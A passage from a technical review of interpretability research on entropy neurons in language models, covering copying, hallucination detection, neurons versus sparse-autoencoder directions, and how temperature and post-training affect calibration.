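The reversal may arise because this neuron promotes rare words, so it sharpens predictions that already favour a rare word. In the earlier example, three tokens make up 90, 9 and 1 percent of all text. Suppose copying gives the rarest a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.05. Subtracting half of the frequency direction then raises the rarest token's probability to 0.98 and reduces the entropy from 0.39 to 0.13 nats. Repeated passages contain many words that are rarer than their competitors, so the neuron would often sharpen predictions there. Sorting the repeated tokens by frequency would test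 this explanation. If it is right, clipping 23.417 should raise the entropy mainly where the copied token is rare.

### Answers based on documents

The repetition experiments used exact copies and short repeated phrases. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) looked for the same link between induction heads and entropy neurons in a more practical setting, retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers a question using documents that a search system has added to its prompt. They used open models of 4 to 13 billion parameters.

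The researchers first ablated the five strongest induction heads while the models gave correct answers that had involved a lot of induction. Loss and entropy both rose more than when they ablated five random heads. So, on balance, induction heads make a model more confident in an answer it takes from a document.

Ablating the induction heads also reduced the overall activation of the entropy neurons in the three models tested, while ablating random heads typically had almost no effect. In a separate test, ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it. So here too, induction heads seem to sharpen the prediction by promoting the copied token, but also activate entropy neurons that partly flatten it again.

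Kuleshova and colleagues selected neurons only by how evenly they affect the logits (low LogitVar). The neurons clearly affect entropy, but the ablations were not repeated with the normalisation step's divisor held fixed, so the experiments don't show how much of that effect depends on changes in the divisor.

The researchers argue that the second effect makes correct answers look uncertain, which would explain why entropy is a poor way to detect hallucinations (here, answers that the documents don't support). To correct for this, they multiplied the entropy of each answer by a measure of how inactive the induction heads were. They evaluated this score by its AUROC, the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random supported one. For long answers to web search questions, the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.72 in LLaMA2 7B and from 0.62 to 0.73 in LLaMA2 13B. For short conversational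 answers, it changed by no more than 0.01 in five of the six models.

Inactive induction heads are themselves a sign of hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73, so combining this measure with entropy could have improved results on long answers even if entropy neurons played no part. Ablating the entropy neurons would test their role more directly, by showing whether entropy alone then separates supported answers from hallucinated ones more accurately.

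### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

*Context Copying Modulation* examined whether entropy neurons make a model less likely to repeat a false statement from its prompt. A typical prompt is "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The answer "Italy" counts as coming from the prompt, "France" as coming from memory, and anything else as neither.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) developed the method behind these prompts in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*. They took facts from a public collection called ParaRel and asked each model to complete them. They counted the model's answer as its memory, even if it was wrong. For each fact, they chose three false answers of the same type, such as other countries, to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. They left out facts whose subject gives away the answer, as in "Croatia's official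 language is Croatian".

The models produced up to ten tokens by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so random sampling could not affect the results. The models already copied most answers from the prompt, so entropy neurons could not increase copying by much.

The 2025 study mean-ablated all of a model's selected entropy neurons at once. In Phi-1.5 there were 12 of them, or about 1.5 per thousand neurons in the last layer. As a control, the researchers drew 100 random sets of the same size from the layer's other neurons and ablated each set. In the table, "random" is the average over these sets:

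| Model | Answers that changed category | Random sets with a smaller effect | From neither to prompt (random) | From memory to prompt (random) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 91% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |

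The fourth column shows the main result. In four of the five models, 2 to 6 percent of the answers that had matched neither source changed to the answer in the prompt after ablation of the entropy neurons, far more than the average for random sets of neurons. The researchers conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context.

However, the effects are small, with at most 1% of answers changing category, and only 0.1% in Pythia-1.4B. The evidence is also weaker in Pythia-1.4B and Mistral 7B, where 7 to 9 of the 100 random sets changed at least as many answers as the entropy neurons did.

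The intervals printed with the random averages, mostly a few tenths of a percentage point, probably describe the uncertainty of the average. They are too narrow to describe how much individual random sets differ. In Mistral 7B, for example, they would leave almost no room for the random sets that changed more answers than the entropy neurons did. The 2.5 percent shift in Phi-1.5 is therefore clearly larger than a typical random set produces, but the intervals don't show how many of the 100 sets came close to it.

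In the study's most striking examples, the ablation changes a model's answer from the one it memorized to the one in the prompt. Phi-1.5, for instance, answers that Kentucky's official language is English, but after the ablation it repeats the prompt's claim that the language is Japanese. Such changes were more common than under random ablation only in Phi-1.5 and Mistral 7B, and were rarer in the other three models, so the results also don't show that memory and prompt generally compete.

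The "neither" category also mixes correct and wrong answers. When the prompt stated that Harney County has its capital city in Taiwan, Llama-3-8B output "Burns", the actual county seat. This counted as "neither" because it matched neither the prompt's "Taiwan" nor "Oregon", the model's output without the false statement. Shifts from "neither" to "prompt" may therefore replace either a correct answer or another wrong one with the prompt's false answer.

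The results also depend on the value that replaces the neurons' activations. When the researchers used each neuron's median activation instead of its mean, only 0.1 percent of Llama-3-8B's answers changed, and 16 percent of the random sets of neurons changed at least as many. When they set the neurons three standard deviations above their means (or to the highest observed value, if that was lower), 99.5 percent of the answers changed. An extreme value can disrupt a network in ways that its normal activity does not, so the mean and median results are better evidence of what the neurons usually contribute.

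The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its mean over the same set of prompts, all of which contain a repetition. That mean may therefore include part of the neuron's usual response to repetition, in which case ablation would remove only the variation around it. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by clipping activations to their average on the first copy or on random text. Using such a baseline for the false statements might reveal a larger effect.

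Another reason to expect small effects is that whether an answer comes from the prompt or from memory seems to be determined before the last layer. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the source from the models' activations. In Pythia-1.4B, a classifier using activations from layer 15 of 24 was correct 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neurons in the last layer would then mostly affect cases where the prompt and memory are still closely matched.

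### How a greedy answer can change

Greedy decoding always picks the highest-ranked token, so an ideal entropy neuron, which does not change the tokens' ranking, should have no effect on these answers.

In GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Pythia, the constant that LayerNorm's learned shift adds to the logits can still change which of two close tokens ranks higher. Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B use RMSNorm, which adds no such constant, so the neurons can change the order only if they write partly outside the null space.

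A very small direct effect is enough to change which answer the model favors. Suppose the answer in the prompt has a logit of 12.0 and another answer has 12.1. If the entropy neurons together contribute 0.15 to the second answer's lead, ablating them puts the prompt's answer ahead by 0.05. The new token then becomes part of the model's input, so one reversal can change the rest of the answer.

Llama-3-8B had the largest shift from "neither" to "prompt" answers. Its changed answers must therefore come from the neurons' direct influence on the logits, not from the change in the divisor that defines an entropy neuron's mechanism. Ablation does increase copying, but in this model that is not evidence that lower confidence reduces copying.

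Greedy decoding is therefore a poor way to study the effect of confidence. When a chatbot samples its words, higher confidence makes it more likely to give its most probable answer, which in these prompts is usually the false one. To measure this, one could record the probability of each complete answer before and after ablation, once with the divisor free to change and once with it held fixed. The difference would show how much of any increase in copying comes from confidence and how much from direct changes to the logits.

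## Whether neurons or learned directions are the better unit

The experiments so far have searched for, matched and ablated single neurons. But only 1 to 5 percent of neurons recur when a model starts training from a different seed. The models may still learn the same features but spread each one over many neurons, in a different mixture each time. The recurring unit would then be a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the entries of an activation vector, and a search for matching neurons would miss most of what the models share.

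Confidence regulation raises a similar question of whether an entropy neuron controls the temperature itself or is only the most visible of many contributors. The final LayerNorm's divisor depends only on the length of the centred residual stream vector, so it is the same whether one neuron wrote the part in the null space or fifty neurons and a few attention heads did.

### Sparse autoencoders

A vector space contains infinitely many directions, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild a language model's activation vectors from a few ingredients. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

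$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training brings $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry of $f$ is a latent, or feature, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. There are usually far more latents than dimensions. For example, each autoencoder in one public set for Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 latents for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream receives only the summed vector, without information about which neurons and heads contributed to it.

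### How well the directions recur

A learned direction can fail to recur because the language model changed or because the autoencoder did. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model fixed and retrained only the autoencoder. Autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained from different seeds on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features. This is a poor result, since the test should be easier than the one for neurons, which have to reappear in a retrained language model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

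The features that don't recur may still have something in common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if some feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. The average feature recurred in about 75 percent of the other runs, and most features recurred either nearly always or almost never. (The figure is not comparable with the 30 percent for Llama, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ.)

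The features that almost never recurred occupied much the same subspace in every run. Each autoencoder seems to cover this region with its own set of axes, as Li, Yosinski and colleagues had found for units in image classifiers. A classifier trained to identify one autoencoder's unstable features from their directions did almost as well on another's, which chance overlap would not explain, although two such regions would overlap a good deal by chance because their effective dimension is about 60 percent of the residual stream's.

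Comparing different language models is harder because their residual streams have different sizes and no common axes. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) ran the same text through two models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated best with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs with no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner.

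They then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models. Their main measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), reduces each set of directions to its most important dimensions, finds the combinations of those dimensions that correlate best across the pairs, and averages the correlations. A score of 1 means a linear transformation can map one arrangement onto the other. Layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between features, gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs.

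Features for related concepts often matched well too. A group of 24 emotion features scored 0.83 between layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, against 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. Country features scored 0.72 in the same comparison. They scored only 0.39 between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, which was not significantly different from the score for shuffled pairs.

These scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, typically about 20 percent, and one filter kept only pairs that already responded to some of the same words. Lan and colleagues also set no minimum correlation for a pair and did not subtract a rotated baseline, which Gurnee and colleagues had done for neurons. Their result is good evidence that models place matching features in similar relations to one another, but it doesn't show what share of directions recur, and that share may be no higher than it is for neurons.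 To compare the two directly, researchers could train autoencoders on several GPT-2 models with different seeds and apply the same excess-correlation test to latents and neurons.

### Autoencoder latents in the null space

Autoencoders have also found something very like the entropy mechanism. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10 percent of tokens. Autoencoders are supposed to produce rare, specific features, and some researchers suspected that these dense latents were an accident of training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace the dense latents span from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the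 residual stream.

In the last layer, many dense latents read from the effective null space. For each latent, the researchers measured the fraction of its encoder weights' length that lies in the ten directions to which the unembedding matrix responds least. Only 0.4 percent of latents exceeded 0.2, but they made up 40 percent of the layer's dense latents. This cutoff is lenient, since 0.2 of the length is only 4 percent of the squared length. That is still about three times the share a random direction would have, but the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small point almost exclusively into the null space.

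Sun and colleagues then took the latents with fractions above 0.3 and removed each one's direction from the residual stream by replacing the component along it with a constant. Some of these removals changed the entropy of the prediction much more than removing random latents did. Removing latent 14325 had by far the largest effect, and it lowered the entropy. The effect shrank substantially when the researchers held RMSNorm's divisor at its original value. Stolfo and colleagues had used the same test on neurons, and the result suggests that the latent, like those neurons, affects entropy through the divisor.

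Latents 14325 and 13748 point in nearly opposite directions. Because latent activations can't be negative, an autoencoder needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. The pair's combined activation correlates strongly with the model's entropy. The pair resembles L23.945 and L22.2882, the two opposed neurons in GPT-2 Medium that led Gurnee and colleagues to propose a "global uncertainty direction".

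Other null-space latents had a negligible effect on entropy, so lying in the null space isn't enough to make a latent, or a neuron, a regulator of confidence. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of these latents carry the attention-sink signal that Cancedda described. Others may contribute too little to the vector's length to have much effect. If a direction holds 1 percent of the vector's squared length, removing it scales up the logits by only half a percent.

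The experiment supports the entropy mechanism because the autoencoder learned its directions without any information about the unembedding matrix or the entropy, yet one of them lies partly in the matrix's null space and affects entropy largely through the normalisation step. The experiment also extends the evidence for the mechanism to Gemma 2.

Removing the direction of latent 14325 gives weaker evidence for entropy neurons as such, because it removes everything that any component has written along that direction, including attention heads and neurons in earlier layers. The last layer's entropy neurons might contribute most of that or very little. One could find out by projecting the output of every head and neuron onto the direction and checking which of them account for the variation along it from token to token. If a handful of last-layer neurons did, the latent would reflect the same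 mechanism as those neurons. If the variation came from all over the network, the neurons would be one part of a wider system for setting the temperature.

The position along the direction shows how much the model is flattening its prediction, but a neuron's input weights and activation function determine when the flattening happens. The direction therefore seems the better unit for measuring the temperature, while the neurons and attention heads that write to it seem better for explaining how the model sets that temperature.

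A direction also does not always have one fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. The null-space direction is a simple case of the same problem. A neuron that keeps writing the same way along it can first sharpen the prediction and then flatten it, so adding more of the direction lowers confidence over only part of the range.

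### The case for neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders mainly because they thought neurons were too tangled to study. Several results from 2026 suggest they gave up on neurons too early.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked the units by their estimated influence, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest. Let $m$ be the average lead of the correct verb's logit over that of the wrong form. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

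$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ means that all the units are ablated. If the lead is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit ablated and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.95.

About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller for the same faithfulness.

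Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because they treated the entries of the MLP block's output vector as neurons, although each entry is a sum over all the neurons in the block. Using the actual neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. Neurons are also exact, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction always leaves an error that no feature describes.

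This success does not extend to entropy neurons, because the method was very unlikely to find them. Like direct logit attribution, it treats RMSNorm's divisor as a constant when it estimates a neuron's influence, so a last-layer neuron that writes only into the null space gets a score of about zero. The task also measures which of two verbs is more likely, and entropy neurons mostly leave that unchanged.

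In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) makes the boldest claim for neurons. He was one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, which helped persuade the field that many neurons mix unrelated concepts, and he now thinks they misread the evidence. He counts each sign of a neuron's activation as a separate "pole", so a gated neuron that fires both positively and negatively has two. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

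Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things developed those triggers from related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so its triggers look arbitrary if you examine it only after training.

He acknowledges how much the 90 percent figure depends on judgements about how weak an activation to count and what to accept as a single job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Models and tools have improved since then, but part of the rise to 90 percent must come from using a different standard.

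*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tested whether descriptions of neurons make accurate predictions. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model distinguished passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Most neurons had a single causal role or one that greatly outweighed the others, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some are polysemantic.

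They also found that setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. They take this to mean that a neuron's strong activations are the ones that matter. But weak activations could still contribute much to regulating confidence without raising the loss by more than this, since ablating the top three entropy neurons of GPT-2 Medium lowered its entropy but barely changed its loss. Measuring the change in entropy as well as loss would show whether they do.

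A neuron's output can be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) give an example in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper, although its triggers alone make it look like a mixture of unrelated concepts. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

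This finding has to be reconciled with *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, which split single neurons' output weights into several parts, each promoting its own set of tokens. A neuron writes the same vector, up to size and sign, whenever it fires, so all of those parts should be present each time. Both findings can be true if the sets are mostly related, or if only one of them matters in a given context. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually still recalls a fact correctly unless they change many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

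*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that neurons chosen to detect harmful text usually did so less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Readable, recurring and important

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three claims about a neuron. A neuron is interpretable if a short description predicts when it fires or what it writes. It recurs if a separately trained model has a neuron that fires on the same tokens. It matters causally if changing it changes what the model does. Researchers often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

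Most interpretable neurons probably don't recur across models. If 90 percent of neurons have one main job and at most 5 percent are universal, then at least 85 percent have one main job and are not universal. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from very different models and the first counts poles. A neuron can be interpretable without recurring because two models can divide the same material in equally sensible ways. Suppose that the words for vans, trucks and buses are equally rare. One model has a neuron for vans and trucks, and the other has one for vans and buses. Both neurons are easy to describe, but their correlation is only about 0.5, so they would fail the test for universality once the rotated baseline is subtracted.

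A unit can also matter even when the text that activates it doesn't reveal its function. Sun and colleagues report that the null-space latents are hard to interpret from the tokens that activate them, and that the tokens they promote are mostly rare fragments the model has barely learned. Anyone selecting only units whose activating tokens are easy to interpret would have rejected latent 14325, despite its large effect on entropy. Researchers came to understand entropy neurons by studying the geometry of their output weights and by ablating them, not by listing the text that activates them.

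Recurrence and causal importance seem to be connected, but differences in activation or weight size could explain some of the evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable autoencoder features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features fire less often, but the larger number removed more than made up for this. However, stable features also tend to have higher activations when they fire, so removing one takes more out of the residual stream. Dravid and colleagues removed neurons that had a match in another model, and differences in weight size leave the same doubt about their comparison.

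Stolfo and colleagues found a group of entropy neurons in every model they examined, which shows that the role recurs across models, but the individual neurons may not. The test for universal neurons compares only when neurons fire, and two models could each have six entropy neurons that together set the temperature in the same way without any neuron in one closely matching a neuron in the other. One could check this in the five GPT-2 models by comparing the total amount that each model's entropy neurons write into the null space on each token. If these totals correlate much better across models than the best-matched single neurons do, the shared unit is the direction, even though individual neurons write to it.

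Recurring neurons may also make up a smaller share of the useful neurons in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number needed still rose about 20-fold, from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. If matches between models grew in Gemma 3 at the rate Dravid and colleagues found elsewhere, they would increase only 6- to 12-fold over the same range. Studying only recurring neurons would then leave out a larger share of the neurons a model uses as model size increases.

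## Whether these neurons can correct overconfidence or steer other behaviour

Entropy neurons are appealing in practice because a handful of them act on every prediction. They work through the final normalisation step, so they affect the model whether it is writing code or answering a medical question, while a neuron that promotes years matters only where a year might follow. Stolfo and colleagues therefore suggest that entropy neurons may be a general-purpose mechanism for calibration. If they are, adjusting a few activations in the last layer might make a model less overconfident on every subject without retraining. It might also change how varied the model's sampled answers are, how often it samples a refusal instead of a guess, and how well entropy identifies its doubtful answers.

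The argument assumes that the neurons have a large enough effect to matter and that the behaviour in question depends on the temperature. The first assumption is doubtful for some models, since ablating the top three neurons of GPT-2 Medium lowered its entropy by only about 3 percent. The second can be checked with simple mathematics.

### What a change of temperature can do

Dividing every logit by a positive number $T$ changes the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities to

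$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)}=\left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}.$$

Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 at a temperature of 2, and 81 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5. They never fall to even or below, so the top token stays on top. A model that always outputs its top token therefore writes the same text at every temperature. (Real entropy neurons can reverse near-ties, because they also have small direct effects on the logits.)

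Rescaling also adds no knowledge about which answer is right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.60 and the right one 0.30, while 100 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 0.10:

| Temperature | Wrong answer | Right answer | The 100 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

Both changes make the right answer less likely, and no temperature raises its probability noticeably above 0.30. The higher temperature also makes the wrong answer less likely, but mostly by replacing it with nonsense.

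A change of temperature therefore matters mainly when the model samples its words or when someone uses its probabilities. For example, a hospital might send every answer with a probability below 0.8 to a doctor. Better calibrated probabilities would make that rule more useful even if none of the answers changed.

For someone who only wants more varied text, raising the sampling temperature is simpler than changing neurons. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that people mostly set temperature by hand when sampling from language models, and cites experiments by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which temperature correlated only very weakly with creativity. A neuron that raised the temperature by the same amount on every token would do nothing that this setting can't already do.

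### One temperature or a different one for each input

Ordinary temperature scaling chooses the $T$ with the lowest loss on labelled examples and applies it to every input, while an entropy neuron's effect changes with the context. This difference matters when a model is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, because a single $T$ can't correct both.

A hypothetical model answers two-option questions, half about history and half about grammar. On history it is 90 percent confident but right only 75 percent of the time. On grammar it is 75 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time.

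| Correction | Confidence on history (75% right) | Confidence on grammar (90% right) | Expected calibration error | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 75% | 0.150 | 0.526 |
| Best single temperature (1.28) | 85% | 70% | 0.148 | 0.517 |
| 2 for history, 0.5 for grammar | 75% | 90% | 0 | 0.444 |

The best single temperature hardly helps, because it makes the model less confident on both history and grammar. Only a temperature that varies with the input can correct the model's confidence on both.

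*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) says that a temperature fitted to one dataset generalises poorly to others. It proposes training a temperature with several components together with the model's weights. The right temperature may also change within a single text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) discusses earlier evidence that a model's entropy per token matches its loss at the start of a text it generates, then climbs as errors accumulate. Such a model would need a lower temperature late in a long answer than at the beginning.

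An entropy neuron could vary the temperature, but only within limits. Halving the temperature for grammar would require halving the length of the residual stream. In LLaMA2 13B, cancelling the whole null-space part would typically multiply the logits by no more than about 1.25. That would raise the confidence on grammar from 75 to 80 percent, well short of 90 percent.

The neuron would also have to fire more strongly on history than on grammar, so something earlier in the network would have to detect where the model is unreliable. A temperature that varies in the wrong way can do harm. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) compared several corrections on a set of science questions, using Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One of them, adaptive temperature scaling, chooses a temperature from the context. It was the strongest rival method on Mistral 7B, but its loss on the correct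 answers exceeded 1.0 in all three models, which the study counts as a substantial deterioration.

The study's own method, which intervenes on attention heads, improved calibration in all three models. On Llama 3.1 8B it also had the best accuracy, loss and Brier score of the methods compared. Better accuracy means the intervention changed some answers, which rescaling the logits cannot do. The result therefore supports correcting confidence inside the network, but provides little evidence about whether adjusting the temperature there would work.

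*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) proposes a more selective correction. The model gives an answer and then fills in a field stating whether it is confident. While the model writes the text between the answer and that field, a linear classifier uses its activations to estimate whether a confident response would be wrong. The method then adjusts attention heads in later layers according to that estimate. It trains the classifier directly on errors, whereas an entropy neuron helps only if pretraining has already given it suitable input weights.

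### Confidence after post-training

The chatbots that people complain are overconfident have gone through post-training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the post-trained model's did not. More recent measurements on open models show the same pattern, though not uniformly.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways. Instruction-tuned models were significantly worse calibrated than base models, whichever chat template the researchers used. The study then showed models a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. It concluded that models are overconfident in their own responses. If a model's confidence in the same answer depends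 on who appears to have given it, one fixed temperature cannot calibrate the model in both cases.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared matched base and instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice benchmarks. Instruction tuning generally lowered the entropy over the answer options but did not consistently improve calibration. Lower entropy can be appropriate when a model becomes more accurate. If its accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent, its average confidence should rise by the same amount. The model becomes overconfident when its confidence rises more than its accuracy.

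One reason this might happen is the training objective. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the pretraining loss encourages calibration. Their argument also applies to supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which uses the same loss, but not to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The theory implies that nothing in the reinforcement learning loss protects calibration, but not that reinforcement learning must damage it.

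A small example shows how the damage could arise. Suppose a model cannot tell two answers apart any better than 60 to 40, and training rewards it only for correct ones. If it gives the likelier answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,p+0.4\,(1-p)=0.4+0.2\,p,$$

which is highest at $p=1$. Training therefore pushes its confidence towards 100 percent while its accuracy stays at 60.

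Something similar seems to happen in models trained on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Their entropy often drops very low, which researchers call entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe collapse is associated with stronger miscalibration.

Entropy neurons could be involved if post-training weakened them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* selected ten of them in each model by their weights, then counted how many appeared in both the base model and a version trained further:

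| Base model | Later version | Entropy neurons in common (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | supervised fine-tuning only | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | full post-training | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | supervised fine-tuning only | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | full post-training | 9 |
| Llama 2 7B | full post-training | 9 |

Two random sets of ten from the roughly 3,600 eligible neurons would have almost none in common. But the overlap is a weak result, because post-training starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them little, so ten neurons of almost any kind would probably still be recognisable afterwards. In Mistral 7B, the overlap is also no lower after full post-training than after supervised fine-tuning, although the theory gives more reason to expect a loss of calibration from full post-training.

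The study concludes from weights alone that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence, but the temperature also depends on how strongly the neurons fire. Suppose a neuron adds a perpendicular null-space vector three-quarters as long as the rest of the residual stream, which gives a temperature of 1.25. If post-training changed earlier layers so that the neuron fired half as strongly, the temperature would fall to 1.07 and the predictions would become sharper, even though the neuron's output weights had not changed. The study therefore leaves open whether entropy neurons contribute to the change in confidence.

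### A calibration direction in the late layers

Confidence regulation may also begin before the last layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked Phi-2's predictions through its 32 layers on MMLU, a large set of four-option multiple-choice questions. After each layer, they applied the final LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix to the residual stream, as if the network ended there.

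Accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. The calibration error kept growing until about layer 28, then fell while accuracy hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues call this last stretch a confidence correction phase, and report similar trends in Llama-3-8B, Mistral 7B and LLaMA2 7B. The intermediate predictions are somewhat artificial because the model never outputs them. But the correction occurs in roughly the layers where suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons in other models, so suppression may contribute to it. The pattern was clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rose gradually through the layers, so calibration was hard to study separately.

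Researchers tested the role of the null space by rebuilding the unembedding matrix without its smallest 5, 10 or 15 percent of singular values. Accuracy stayed largely the same, and calibration error sometimes rose and sometimes fell. They took this to suggest that the null space plays a supporting role.

But the experiment could not have disabled entropy neurons. Removing the unembedding matrix's smallest singular values only eliminates the small direct effect that the corresponding directions had on the logits. Entropy neurons still lengthen the residual stream by writing to those directions, and LayerNorm still divides by that length. A proper test would leave the matrix unchanged and remove the residual stream's component in those directions before the final LayerNorm.

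Their second experiment was an attempt to steer calibration. They took the changes that the last three layers make to the residual stream, scaled each to length 1, and averaged them:

$$\hat c=\frac13\sum_{i=29}^{31}\frac{A_i-A_{i-1}}{\|A_i-A_{i-1}\|},$$

where $A_i$ is the residual stream after layer $i$. Adding a small multiple of $\hat c$ while Phi-2 answered questions reduced its calibration error without harming accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

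This is the closest thing to a general confidence control reported for these models, but it works differently from an entropy neuron. The direction is spread over the whole range of singular values instead of lying in the null space, so adding it changes the logits directly. Adding it also increases the norm of the residual stream, as almost any added vector would, and that alone could flatten the predictions. Adding random vectors of the same norm would show how much the direction itself matters.

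The direction does not carry over to Mistral or LLaMA2. Joshi and colleagues tested only single-token answers, and a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs would be a harder case.

### Guessing rates and token confidence

Some public tests of commercial models measure how often they guess. One is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. It reports how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it does not answer correctly.

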